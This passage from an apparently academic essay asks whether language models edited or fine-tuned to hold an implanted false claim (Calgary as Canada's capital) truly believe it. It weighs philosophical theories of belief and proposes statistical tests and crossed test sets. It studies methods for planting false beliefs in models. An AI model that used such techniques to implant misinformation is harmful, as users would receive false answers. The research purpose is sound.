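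In his 2002 paper, Schwitzgebel suggests that how we judge an excuse depends on how widely the pattern breaks down and how much we care about the circumstances in which it does. Someone who uses a model only in English may reasonably overlook a failure in German, but someone who uses it to fill in tables can't overlook the list entry.

### Between believing and not believing

Some mixed patterns remain even after allowing for every reasonable excuse. Schwitzgebel calls them in-between cases, in which it is not quite right to say either that a person believes something or that they don't. His example is forgetting the telephone number of his last apartment in Berkeley. Soon after he moved out, he could recite it easily. Later he could recall it only with effort, and sometimes not at all. By the time of writing he needed a prompt, and he expected that eventually he would only be able to pick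 it out from several numbers.

In other cases, what a person sincerely judges conflicts with how they act or react. In the paper on professed beliefs, Ben reads in an email that the bridge on his route to work is closed. He realises at once that he will have to go another way, but he drives towards the bridge the next morning and again the day after. Juliet, a philosophy professor, argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent, yet black students never look bright to her on the first day of class, and she is more surprised when a black student makes a good comment than when another student does.

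These two cases resemble the two kinds of failure after a claim is implanted. A model that answers "Ottawa" in German is like Ben, because the old response returns in some circumstances. A model that names Velloria's capital after one wording but produces nothing useful after another is more like Schwitzgebel with his old telephone number. He also mentions people who can confirm a fact when someone states it but can't recall it themselves, as happens to him with the surnames of many college acquaintances. Models show the same pattern when they accept the right answer in a yes-or-no question before they can produce it.

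Schwitzgebel argues that we should expect cases like these if a belief is a cluster of dispositions, because someone can have only part of the cluster. He compares them to a computer that is stable except after a print job. He can simply call it stable if his son wants to play games on an airplane, but a careful description has to include when it crashes. Similarly, a careful answer about Juliet includes the ways she does and doesn't act like someone who believes in equality.

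Several philosophers reject this answer and treat one kind of response as deciding what a person believes. Schwitzgebel reads Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler as holding that a belief is what guides our considered, evidence-sensitive responses, so Juliet believes in equality and her other reactions, which Gendler calls "aliefs", are not beliefs. David Hunter instead gives priority to what people do spontaneously. Schwitzgebel replies that considered and spontaneous responses can't be separated so neatly. Considered judgments often don't adjust to evidence, and habits often do, as when he parks in a new place and heads there from his office without thinking.

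To apply Zimmerman and Gendler's view, one would need to know which of a model's answers counts as considered. A natural candidate is the answer it gives after reasoning in writing. Using that answer could count against an implanted claim, since one edited model called its new fact "fictional" while reasoning and went back to the original answer. On Hunter's view, quick completions would count for more. But the Calgary model's quick completions conflict with each other, so this wouldn't decide between Calgary and Ottawa.

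### Belief without consciousness

Schwitzgebel applies his account to language models in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. He argues that what someone believes depends only on surface facts about them and never directly on how their brain or program works. He counts conscious experience as part of the surface, so if a model has no conscious experiences, it lacks all the phenomenal dispositions and is at best an in-between believer, however consistent its answers are.

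This reason for calling a model an in-between believer applies as much to "Paris is the capital of France" as to the Calgary claim, so it is unrelated to partial generalization. Schwitzgebel sets consciousness aside by introducing the term "belief*" for a state that needs only the right behavioural dispositions and those cognitive dispositions that we can describe in terms of behaviour. He lists five conditions under which a language model might have a belief* that P. The right-hand column applies them to the running example.

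| Condition for a belief* that P | How to test the Calgary model |
|---|---|
| It consistently gives P when someone asks directly | Ask for the capital in sentences, questions, lists and German |
| It often gives P when P matters to something else it is writing | Ask for a travel plan that includes the parliament |
| It rarely denies P, claims not to know, or denies what clearly follows from P | Look for "Ottawa" or "Ontario" in its answers |
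| It draws conclusions from P and its other beliefs* when they matter | Ask which province the capital is in |
| It keeps to all this unless it gets new evidence against P | Ask again after a user has expressed doubt without giving a reason |

Answering "Ottawa" in German counts against both the first and third conditions. Schwitzgebel sets no threshold for how well the conditions must be met, since he thinks imprecise conditions suit a concept with fuzzy borders. In his view, the description only has to work for the purpose at hand.

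In March 2025, he found that language models did not generally meet these conditions. ChatGPT 4.5 changed its answer on whether waffles are better than eggs. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron and then reasoned its way to cobalt. But he thought that models were stable enough about widely known facts, such as the capital of France, to have beliefs* about them. Those models are now old, and he expected the situation to change quickly. His test of a belief* still applies to newer models, though, and a model that passes it on almost everything else can fail it on an implanted claim.

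### Stored but out of reach

Representationalists think that the surface facts leave something out. They hold that to believe P is to have a mental representation with the content P that plays the right role in thinking. Schwitzgebel had objected that a representation is either there or not, which leaves no room for in-between cases. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, reply that he confuses storing a fact with accessing it. Storage may be all or nothing, but access comes in degrees. Representations can differ in how many mental systems can access them, how easily and under how many conditions, and in how much they influence behaviour.

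Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, apply this to another of Schwitzgebel's examples, in which someone gradually forgets that an old friend's name is Konstantin. They argue that if the person can still pick the name from a list after twenty years, the representation must still be in the brain. Ben's case needs a different explanation. Either an old belief that the bridge is open still controls his driving, or he fails to access the new belief and falls back on habit. They conclude that Schwitzgebel puts several conditions under one label, and that representationalists can explain each of them.

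Moore and Botterill also doubt that most beliefs have a stereotype, because what people do with a belief depends on what else they think and want. Socrates believed that there was enough hemlock in the cup to kill him, and he drank it. One person who believes it is 6:30 a.m. jumps out of bed, while another goes back to sleep. Moore and Botterill describe some stereotypes as "lamentably thin", because a belief about history or geography, such as what Norway's capital used to be called, may have no regular effect except that people who want to be informative will assert it.

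Their objection also applies to the Calgary claim, which is the same sort of quiz knowledge. If the stereotype contains little more than giving the right answer when asked, a model that fails to answer in German or in a list lacks a large part of it. A dispositionalist can add tests such as the travel plan, but the tester must then choose how much each should count.

For a representationalist, the important questions are whether the edit gave the model a representation with the content that Calgary is Canada's capital and, if so, why other queries fail to access it. Correct answers in English don't show that the model has this representation, because the edit might have given it something narrower, such as a tendency to write "Calgary" after English words about the capital of Canada. If success with any cue were enough to show that a model had stored the fact, a model that could only recite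 the training sentence would qualify, and every partial failure would count as failed access.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, review the main theories of what makes an internal state represent something, which may be the information it carries, its causes, a structure that matches what it represents, or its function. They argue that language models meet key conditions of each theory. Their argument supports the general claim that models have representations, but a tester would still have to work out what a particular edit represents.

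Access is easier to study in a model than in a person. In Pythia-410M, swapping vectors made capitals retrievable from a list entry without changing the weights, so Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would call the original failure one of access. When English edits were tested in Hindi, realigning the two languages' keys did not produce a comparable repair. A model that gives the Calgary answer only in English sentences might therefore fail to access the claim from a list entry, but lack the claim altogether in another language.

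Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also suggest using response times to distinguish what people have stored from what they work out. Someone who has stored "there are eight planets" should confirm it faster than "there are fewer than 127 planets". This test can't be applied directly to language models, because a standard model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token. A tester could instead check whether the model answers at once or only after writing out intermediate steps.

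Schwitzgebel's best answer to the division between storage and access is his example of gradually forgetting a telephone number he used to have. He accepts that psychologists' distinction between recall and recognition describes part of how he forgets it. But he considers the distinction a crude way to divide a long series of small changes, in which different prompts stop working at different times. He thinks that once we know which prompts work, there is no further question about whether he really believes that this was his number.

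Moore and Botterill partly agree. They say that having a representation doesn't settle what a person really believes, and that the answer may be vague. But they reject the idea that the investigation ends with a list of dispositions, because the dispositions themselves need explaining. Schwitzgebel allows that a representation may fill its role only partly, so representationalists can have in-between cases too. In a later paper, *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), he challenges representationalists to say which of the many nearly equivalent representations of a fact a person is supposed to have stored.

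Dispositionalists and representationalists would still disagree about two models that give identical answers to every question if one had stored the Calgary claim in a form it could use to answer German questions but can't currently retrieve for them, and the other had stored only some English associations. A dispositionalist would say the two models have the same belief, or the same in-between state, while a representationalist would say they differ. A little training on unrelated German questions might reveal the difference by making the claim available in the first model but not the second. A dispositionalist could reply that the response to training is itself a disposition, but it is far from the ordinary stereotype of a belief.

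### Confidence that depends on the question

A simpler idea is that the Calgary model is unsure. People believe things with different degrees of confidence, which statisticians express as numbers from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Schwitzgebel quotes Darrell Rowbottom's 2007 proposal that an in-between believer may be someone whose degree of belief is "highly sensitive to changes in context". On this view, Ben is confident that the bridge is closed when he reads the email and much less confident when he is driving.

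Language models calculate a probability for every answer, so the idea seems to suit them, but a single number can't show how those probabilities vary from one query to another. Suppose one model gives Calgary a probability of 0.95 in English and 0.05 in German, and another gives it 0.50 in both. Both average 0.50, though the first is confident of opposite answers in the two languages and the second is uncertain in both. Schwitzgebel makes the same point about people with in-between states of belief, who may feel quite sure of one thing in some situations and of the opposite in others.

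Rowbottom's version avoids the average by letting confidence change with the context. Schwitzgebel replies that this version can't describe a person's overall attitude. When Juliet is mowing the lawn and thinking about nothing related to race, she still has some attitude to the equality of races, and Rowbottom's version doesn't specify it. She can also judge an essay on equality to be right while undervaluing it because a black student wrote it, so both attitudes may be active at once. The lawn problem is even simpler for a language model, which computes no probabilities between prompts, although we may still want to know what it believes about Canada.

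This approach requires a measure of the model's confidence in each context and a reason why the context should change it. Evidence can rationally change confidence, but switching from English to German provides no new evidence about Canada. The probability of the next word is also a poor measure of confidence. After "The capital of Canada is", a model may give "Calgary" a probability of only 0.4 because it gives 0.5 to "located", even if it has no doubt about which city is the capital.

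With people, researchers can use money to elicit honest answers. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe a payment that depends on the confidence x that a person reports: 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² if it is false. For someone whose real confidence is p, a little algebra gives an expected payment of

1 − p(1 − p) − (x − p)²

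The expected payment is highest when x = p, so people expect to earn the most by reporting their actual confidence. A person who is 70% confident expects 79 cents for reporting 0.7 and only 70 cents for claiming to be certain. This method doesn't work on language models because a model can't receive the money, and whether the money would matter to it is unclear.

### Beliefs in separate fragments

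A person may also give conflicting answers because they have several sets of beliefs and use different ones at different times. Philosophers call this fragmentation. The philosopher David Lewis gave himself as an example. He believed that Nassau Street ran north to south, that it was parallel to a certain railroad, and that the railroad ran east to west. These can't all be true, but he hadn't considered them together.

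Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum favour a literal version, in which the mind stores beliefs in separate places. On their view, Juliet believes both that the races are equal and that they aren't. One belief guides her planning and speech, and the other guides her quick reactions. Schwitzgebel thinks that saying she believes both only causes confusion, because nobody can closely match the stereotypes of two opposite beliefs. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that this description captures something true about how her mind is organised.

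Others accept fragmentation without stored representations. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum count Lewis, Robert Stalnaker, Andy Egan, and Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo among them. If beliefs are dispositions, a fragment is roughly the information that guides a person in one kind of situation, so a person may use one fragment to answer a question and another on a familiar road. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that the versions by Elga, Egan and Rayo only restate what we observed. If someone acts on P in one situation and not in another, assigning the two situations different fragments doesn't explain why.

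The same objection applies to a model with an "English fragment" that contains Calgary and a "German fragment" that contains Ottawa. To show that the fragments are more than labels, a tester would have to find that the answers within each language are consistent with each other. The model should place the capital in Ontario and the parliament in Ottawa when asked in German, and use Alberta and Calgary when asked in English. If its English answers name Calgary as the capital but still place the capital in Ontario, the division doesn't follow language. The tester should also define the fragments before looking at the answers, since a fragment can always be defined afterward to include only the questions that happened to work. This is a real danger with reversed questions, which often fail even in English and so would need a fragment of their own, and each awkward layout might need another.

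Fragmentation fits an overridden fact better than an added one. If the Velloria model knows the invented capital in English but has no answer in German, the two sets of information don't conflict, because the German fragment, if there is one, just lacks the fact.

### The interpretation that works best

Interpretationism, associated with Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, holds that someone believes P if attributing that belief is a useful way to make sense of their behaviour as a whole. It has much in common with dispositionalism, and Schwitzgebel points out that it also allows in-between cases, because an interpretation can fit behaviour more or less well.

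An interpretationist would compare several descriptions of the Calgary model. "It believes that Calgary is the capital" predicts the English answers but gets the German one wrong. "It believes that Ottawa is the capital" does the reverse. "It completes English sentences about Canada's capital with 'Calgary'" gets both right but predicts little about travel plans or provinces. The best description therefore depends on how the model handles tasks the edit was not designed for, and on how much extra complexity is worth accepting for a few more correct predictions.

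Interpretation needs a starting assumption, which philosophers call the principle of charity. According to Herrmann and Levinstein, Davidson assumes that the subject's beliefs are mostly true, since otherwise we couldn't make sense of them. Under that assumption, a model can still have one false belief about Canada if it knows many true things about the country. In Lewis's version, we ask which errors we would have made with the same evidence and training. This suits synthetic documents well, because someone who read thousands of articles about the new capital might reasonably believe them. It suits ROME less well, because directly changing a weight matrix gives the model no evidence for the new claim, so an interpreter who follows Lewis has less reason to attribute the false belief.

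All this assumes that a model can have beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine the alternative view that language models are cultural technologies like printing presses, which pass on information without creating anything new. They defend part of this view by showing how even new text could take its meaning from the human writing it derives from, but they argue that the view has trouble explaining how a model could refer to something new. If the view is right, the Calgary edit is more like a misprint in some copies of an atlas, and the question of what the model believes doesn't arise.

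### Requirements for a belief inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein think that behaviour alone is a poor guide to belief in language models. The models mostly just produce text, and it isn't clear that they have preferences, but researchers can inspect and change everything inside them. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, something that marks a sentence as true or false and affects what the model writes. Researchers usually search for it with simple classifiers, known as probes. Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements for such a representation, each of which it can meet to some degree.

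- **Accuracy.** What the probe reads should mostly be true on settled facts that the model ought to know.
- **Coherence.** It should respect logic and stay the same when a sentence changes but its meaning doesn't. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same reading.
- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading the state should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
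- **Use.** The model should rely on the representation. If researchers flip the mark on "umbrellas help keep people dry", the model should start giving worse advice about rain.

The accuracy requirement still makes sense when the claim is false, because it applies to the representation in general, and only on questions where the model should know the answer. Once a probe works on those questions, researchers can use it to look for false beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein also allow that for models trained on synthetic data, it may be better to ask whether a belief is reasonable given the training.

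None of the requirements is enough by itself. The two researchers had earlier tested a probe that seemed to detect truth with over 80% accuracy on common facts. When they added sentences with "not", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. It had probably learned some other property that the true sentences in the original set shared. They also report weak evidence against uniformity from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, in whose work the internal direction that marked truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

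To examine the Calgary model, one would first need a probe that meets these requirements on ordinary facts in both English and German. Herrmann and Levinstein don't discuss translation, but a translated sentence keeps its meaning, so their coherence requirement should apply. It should also apply to "Calgary is the capital of Canada" and "The capital of Canada is Calgary", which mean the same thing. One would then run the probe on each version of the claim and alter the representation it reads to see whether the model's answers change accordingly.

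If the probe classified the claim as true in English and false in German, the model would fail the coherence requirement on this claim. It could still have beliefs, because coherence is a matter of degree and people aren't perfectly coherent either. If the probe classified the claim as true in both languages but the model still wrote "Ottawa" in German, the failure would occur somewhere between judging the sentence and producing the answer. The classifiers that labeled some of Slocum and colleagues' implanted falsehoods as true meet only part of this standard, since they don't show that the model uses what they detect to write its answers.

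## How can one test whether scattered answers express one belief?

Suppose a tester asks two edited models the same eight questions about Canada's capital, ten times per question. Model A gives the implanted answer, Calgary, at random, with a probability of one half on every question. Model B always gives it on four of the questions and never on the other four. Both models give the implanted answer about half the time, so their overall scores don't show how differently they behave.

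The two models differ in how much the share of Calgary answers varies across the eight questions. This variance is the average squared difference between each question's share and 0.5. For model B, every share is 1 or 0, so the variance is 0.5² = 0.25. Model A's shares differ only by chance, and with ten random answers per question the expected variance is 0.5 × 0.5 / 10 = 0.025. Model B's variance is therefore ten times what chance alone would be expected to produce.

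The comparison needs repeated answers. With one answer per question, both models would produce a row of hits and misses, and the average would be 0.25 for each. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give a formula that removes the luck:

between-question variance = V − W/R

Here V is the observed variance between questions, R is the number of runs, and W is the average variance within a question. They estimate W by averaging R/(R − 1) × p(1 − p) across questions, where p is the share of successes on each question. Model A should have a W of about 0.25, which leaves 0.025 − 0.025 = 0. Model B has a W of zero, so the full 0.25 remains.

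Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five times or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems, which is much closer to model B than to model A. But they used a low temperature, which makes a model pick its words less randomly. At temperature zero, a model that gives Calgary a probability of 0.51 and Ottawa 0.49 would answer "Calgary" every time and look like model B. A tester should therefore sample at a higher temperature or read the probabilities directly.

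The variance also affects how reliable the average is. If the tester treats model B's 80 answers as independent, the standard error of its 50% score is about 6 percentage points. But the 80 answers amount to only eight independent results, so the standard error is about 18 points when the score is used as an estimate for new questions of the same kind. The score for these eight questions alone has hardly any uncertainty, since asking them again would not change the answers.

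To explain a model's scattered answers, one has to check whether some of them predict others, because variance doesn't distinguish between the possible explanations. The four questions model B fails may all be in German, or they may have nothing in common. Model A may be unsure about the capital, or it may be guessing between two names it has learned to produce.

### One hidden number

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) propose a test based on the idea that if a model has a degree of belief about something, a single number should be enough to predict its answers to many different questions about it.

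Smolin and Wilder tested nine models in three domains, with 500 cases in each. In the first domain, screening for kidney disease, each case is a patient's profile, and the unknown fact is whether the patient has the disease. In the second, the party game Werewolf, it is whether a certain player is a werewolf. In the third, social science experiments, the model predicts which of two conditions gives the higher result. Smolin and Wilder gave each model 16 prompts per case. Three were different ways of asking how likely the event was, and 13 were requests for a decision.

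They assume that each case has a hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision j,

log-odds of "yes" = αⱼ + βⱼ × log(z / (1 − z)), with βⱼ > 0

The number αⱼ sets how readily the model answers yes to that prompt, and βⱼ sets how strongly the answer depends on the belief. Suppose both are 2 for a prompt asking whether to screen a patient. The model then recommends screening 88% of the time when z = 0.5, but only 8% when z = 0.1. Because βⱼ is positive, a stronger belief can never make "yes" less likely. When the prompt asks for a probability, the model's answers should scatter around z.

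Smolin and Wilder estimated the α and β values on one set of cases. For each new case, they worked out z from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. In one version, they predicted the 13 decisions from the three likelihood answers, and in the other they predicted the likelihood answers from the decisions.

For the strongest models, the predictions ordered 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much worse for weak models. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, or using more flexible curves, did not improve them. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

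Some of the prompts posed the same decision in different ways. A model could be told to screen anyone with at least a one-in-three chance of disease, to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to consider a bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise. Weaker models often applied different thresholds to these prompts and tended to be more cautious about bets. Smolin and Wilder argue that such a model may still have one degree of belief that it turns into answers inconsistently. The strongest model they examined for this, GPT-5.6 Terra, showed little of this inconsistency.

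Smolin and Wilder did not test implanted claims. Each prompt contained the full profile or transcript, so a model could work out every answer from the same evidence and give answers that agreed without any stored belief, whereas an implanted claim has to come from the weights. Their prompts varied the kind of decision but did not test translation or reversal. The researchers also asked for reasoning before the answer, and in two models they examined more closely, about half of the variation in the probabilities given for the same case came from differences in that reasoning.

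### Applying the test to implanted claims

The method could be adapted by treating each implanted claim as a case:

1. Implant a few hundred claims with different amounts of training, so that some hold firmly and others barely.
2. Ask about each claim in many ways, and estimate α and β for each way on most of the claims.
3. For each remaining claim, estimate z from the English sentences alone, then predict the answers in German, in list entries and in reverse.

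Here the hidden variable would be how firmly the model holds a claim, and each way of asking about the claim would have its own difficulty. The model's answers should match a firmly held claim however the question is asked, but match a weaker one only when the question is easy.

In a hypothetical set of 100 claims, 50 fail in German and 50 fail as list entries. If one number per claim explains the failures, and chance plays little part, these should be nearly the same 50 claims. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, only about 25 claims should fail both tests. The average scores are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to distinguish them. A tester could also give each claim one number for English and another for German. If two numbers predicted new answers clearly better than one, that would support the idea of separate fragments of belief.

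The reversal curse would be a problem for this test. If every claim succeeds in the forward direction and fails in reverse, the formula can fit the results perfectly without using the hidden number, by making α very high for forward questions and very low for reverse ones. Smolin and Wilder partly guard against this, since their measure of explained variation compares each prediction with the average answer to the same prompt. A tester would still need to report the α values to show whether a form of question fails for every claim.

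The plausibility of the claims could also produce a misleadingly good fit. Models often prefer a plausible false claim before any training on it, and may do so in every language and format. The hidden number would then measure how believable the claims are rather than how well the training worked.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) have come closest to running such a test on trained-in beliefs, in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They took six beliefs about the self from cognitive therapy, such as being incapable or being lovable. They trained ten models, with 1.7 to 70 billion weights, on short first-person reactions to everyday events like a late bus. Each reaction expressed one belief, almost always without naming it. The models then chose between six replies, one for each belief, in situations that tested other things, such as how they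 explain events, what they remember and how they cope.

The share of replies that matched the trained belief rose from 16.7%, the level expected by chance, to between 31% and 41%. Wu and colleagues then compared two descriptions of the changes across the five kinds of situation not used in training. One gave each kind its own pattern, and the other used a single pattern that varied only in strength. Both explained 42% of the variation in a model left out of the fitting, so the separate patterns explained no more of it than the single one.

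One would expect this result if a single belief lay behind the answers, but the analysis was exploratory, and 42% leaves much unexplained. The test also used the same six-option layout throughout, and the models never had to write an answer. A belief about oneself may spread more easily than a fact about Canada's capital, since it affects how one would respond to nearly anything. In behavioural tests, models trained to believe they were incapable said "I don't know" three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief, when asked factual questions they had been able to answer.

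### Consistency with related facts

Other researchers look at how a claim fits with the rest of what a model says. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) did this early on in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, using models of about 100 million weights. When the models got a statement right (a viper is a vertebrate), they accepted what followed from it (a viper has a brain) 85.6% of the time. But when they denied the conclusion, they also denied the premise, as logic requires, only 16.5% of the time.

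Hase and colleagues then corrected wrong answers by changing the weights. Agreement between paraphrases rose from 61.4% to 94.5% on one dataset and from 24.7% to 84.6% on a harder one, so an edit can make inconsistent answers consistent. Accuracy on statements that followed from the corrected one rose from 58.3% to 75.5%, but the first figure isn't a fair baseline because the models had rejected the premise and so had no reason to accept the conclusion. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, tested later models on the same data and avoided this problem by counting only cases where the model accepted both the premise and the link to the conclusion.

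A more recent measure, neighbourhood consistency, combines a fact with related ones. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 2,000 facts and about eight neighbours for each, which were prerequisites, implications or facts on the same theme. If p₀ is how often the model answers the main question correctly and p₁ to pₘ are the rates for its m neighbours, the score is

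p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Xu and colleagues tested which correct answers survive pressure. They began with 995 questions that one Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%, so perfect repetition is evidently a poor sign of a firm belief. The main experiment used milder pressure and compared the 35% of such consistently answered facts with the highest neighbourhood scores to the 35% with the lowest. With peers present, accuracy for Qwen3 fell by 17.6% in the high group and 28.8% in the low group, and three other models showed similar gaps.

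They also taught a model 100 facts it had not known. After training on paraphrased questions, it answered 92.4% correctly, but only 30.9% on average under pressure. Training it instead to give the same answer whatever text came before the question raised accuracy under pressure to 60.6%. The tests also put text before the question, so this training closely resembled them.

The score's weakness for implanted claims is its choice of neighbours. Xu and colleagues derive them from the right answer, so the neighbours of the Calgary claim might include the fact that Calgary is in Alberta. The model knew that before the edit, so it would get credit whether or not it now treats Calgary as the capital. Only neighbours whose answers should change with the claim are useful here.

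The multiplication also oddly ranks Model A, which answers at random, above Model B in the opening example. If one of the eight questions is the main one and the other seven are its neighbours, Model A scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Model B scores zero even if it always gets the main question right, because a single neighbour that always fails makes the product zero.

### Support from the rest of a model's beliefs

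Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, start from an idea in formal epistemology, that a belief is stable if it stays probable when one assumes other things one doesn't reject. Their measure for a belief P is

stability of P = share of statements x for which Pr(P given x) > t

where x runs over all the other statements in the test that the model either believes or has no view on, and t is the lowest probability among the statements it believes. If 900 out of 1,000 such statements leave P above the threshold, its stability is 0.9.

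A model doesn't output these probabilities, so Dies and colleagues used classifiers to read them from its internal states. One classifier sorted statements into true, false and neither. Another read the model's state after sentences of the form "Given x, P". They did this for 12 models with 3 to 72 billion weights, on statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words.

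A belief's strength alone explained less than half of the variation in its stability. Dies and colleagues then paired beliefs of equal strength but different stability and had a simulated user challenge them three times. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's confidence in its answer changed more, on average, for the less stable belief.

That evidence is limited, because the differences were small and the 95% confidence interval included zero in 24 of the 36 combinations. The size of the stability score also depended heavily on the method used to estimate the conditional probabilities, and one alternative classifier gave less consistent results. Because the measure relies on classifiers, the requirements that Herrmann and Levinstein set for reading beliefs from internal states apply to it too.

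Another difficulty is that the measure counts all statements equally, as Dies and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the Calgary model has not rejected the statement that Ottawa is the capital. Assuming that statement should overturn the Calgary claim, and this is the effect a tester wants to detect. But if the other 999 statements are about unrelated cities and do not affect the claim, its stability is still 0.999. For an implanted claim, it would be better to report separately the effect of assuming the old answer and its consequences. Neither Dies and colleagues nor Smolin and Wilder have tried their measure on edited models.

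### What a good test set needs

Most tests of implanted claims change one thing at a time. They reword the English sentence, or translate it, or turn it into a list entry. A crossed test set includes the combinations too. For the Calgary claim, one wording of each could look like this:

| | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|
| English sentence | "The capital of Canada is" | "Calgary is the capital of" |
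| English list entry | "- Capital of Canada:" | "- Country with the capital Calgary:" |
| German sentence | "Die Hauptstadt von Kanada ist" | "Calgary ist die Hauptstadt von" |
| German list entry | "- Hauptstadt von Kanada:" | "- Land mit der Hauptstadt Calgary:" |

A second wording of each question brings the total to 16. Suppose the model's answers match the implanted claim 95% of the time in English sentences, and 70% in both English lists and German sentences. If the rate for German lists is 45%, the two drops simply add up. If it is 5%, combining German with lists makes the task much harder than the separate drops suggest, which only a test that includes German lists can show. Reversed questions belong in the set only if they have a single right answer, as they do for capitals.

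*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats prompts as interchangeable only if they measure the same thing, with the same task, answer format and scoring. Two English paraphrases meet this condition, but an English sentence and a German list entry don't. A tester should therefore report the differences between languages, directions and formats instead of averaging all 16 prompts together.

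How often to repeat each question depends on what questions cost. Zhou and colleagues derive the most efficient number of runs as

R* = √(W × cost of a new question / (between-question variance × cost of a run))

In their programming data, W was about 0.28 times the between-question variance. If a carefully checked translation costs 100 times as much as one more run, this gives about five runs. The ratio may differ for implanted claims, but two or three runs on part of the test set would give a rough estimate of it.

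The tester should put the same questions to the unedited model, and ideally to a third copy given the same kind of training on unrelated material. When Wu and colleagues trained models on emotionally neutral replies, the share of answers expressing the belief of being worthy rose by 14 to 24 percentage points. A tester who compared these models only with the unedited one would have mistaken that rise for an implanted belief.

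Implanted claims can also be compared with ordinary facts, a comparison that Slocum and colleagues included in their idea of belief depth. For each implanted claim, the test set should contain a fact of the same type that the model learned in its original training, such as the capital of Australia. The model should get both right about equally often in a plain English sentence, and the names in them should be about equally common where possible. If the model gets the natural fact wrong just as often when it is an entry in a German list, failure on the implanted claim there is little evidence about the implant. The same pairing would give the hidden-number test a standard, since answers about implanted claims would only need to be as consistent with one another as answers about facts the model already knew.

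Finally, the tester should count reversions and blank failures separately, since two models that each give "Calgary" in half of their German answers may fail in different ways in the rest. The tester should also keep a separate count of answers that give both Calgary and Ottawa, and separate totals for tests of overridden facts and tests of added facts.

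## Is a patchy claim an in-between belief or a failed edit?

A patchy claim can be both. Calling it a failed edit compares the result with what the editor wanted, while calling it an in-between belief describes what the model tends to say and do, regardless of the editor's goal.

Suppose two companies use the same Calgary model, which names Calgary in English sentences and Ottawa in German ones. The edit worked for the first company, which runs an English quiz and only wanted a new answer to one question. It failed for the second, which runs a travel service in six languages. The model's dispositions are the same for both, so whether it believes the claim can't depend on which company is using it.

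An edit can also succeed without producing a belief, if the editor only wanted a fixed reply. It can fail even though the model fully believes the claim, for instance if the model now also gives Calgary as the capital of Australia.

The harder dispute is whether a model with patchy answers at least partly believes the claim or only associates certain cues with the word "Calgary".

### What should the edited model have said?

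We can call an edit failed only if we know what success would look like. Success is easy to define for the German version of the Calgary claim but harder to define for the claim's consequences. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) treats editing as belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. Under the classical theory, known as AGM after its three inventors, the agent should stay consistent and give up the beliefs that explain least. Philosophers have proposed many rules for choosing those beliefs, but none is generally accepted.

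One of their examples is a model that learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots. The new fact doesn't settle whether both are American, both Canadian, or both something else. The Calgary claim leaves a similar gap. If Calgary is the capital, the parliament may have moved there, or it may still sit in Ottawa, much as the Dutch parliament sits in The Hague although Amsterdam is the capital. A model that sends visitors to Ottawa to see the parliament has therefore not clearly failed, and a tester who counts that answer as a reversion is assuming something the edit never specified. Slocum and colleagues give this problem as one reason for implanting descriptions of several paragraphs, which can specify, for example, whether a year on Earth keeps its length under an inverse cube law of gravity.

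Hase and colleagues also built a test in which the right response can be calculated. They trained a model with 83 million weights from scratch on 100,000 facts about a made-up world, where some facts make others likely. For instance, a person's place of study affects their probable occupation. They used a statistical model fitted to the same text as the ideal reasoner, then changed single facts in the trained model by fine-tuning. The edited model always gave the new answer to the trained prompt. But when the ideal reasoner also changed its answer about a related fact, the edited model gave that new answer only 1% of the time.

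This is a striking failure, but the standard used to judge it is debatable. That standard is an ideal reasoner that infers a person's occupation from the occupations of everyone with the same education. In one example, after learning that Grace Stone Coates studied somewhere else, the reasoner concludes that she is probably a politician, not a Hollywood producer. Someone who had repeatedly read that Coates was a producer might reasonably still believe it. The researchers accept that other ideal reasoners are possible.

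Even with an agreed standard, it would be unclear what had failed when an edit didn't generalize. Hase and colleagues list three possible causes: the editing method, the model's general ability to keep its beliefs consistent, and a tendency to imitate the many people who wrote its training text instead of holding one view. If the third cause is at work, the Calgary edit may have changed the model's picture of what English-speaking authors think, but not of what German authors think. That would fit the finding that training a model to pretend a claim was true did not make it assert the claim later.

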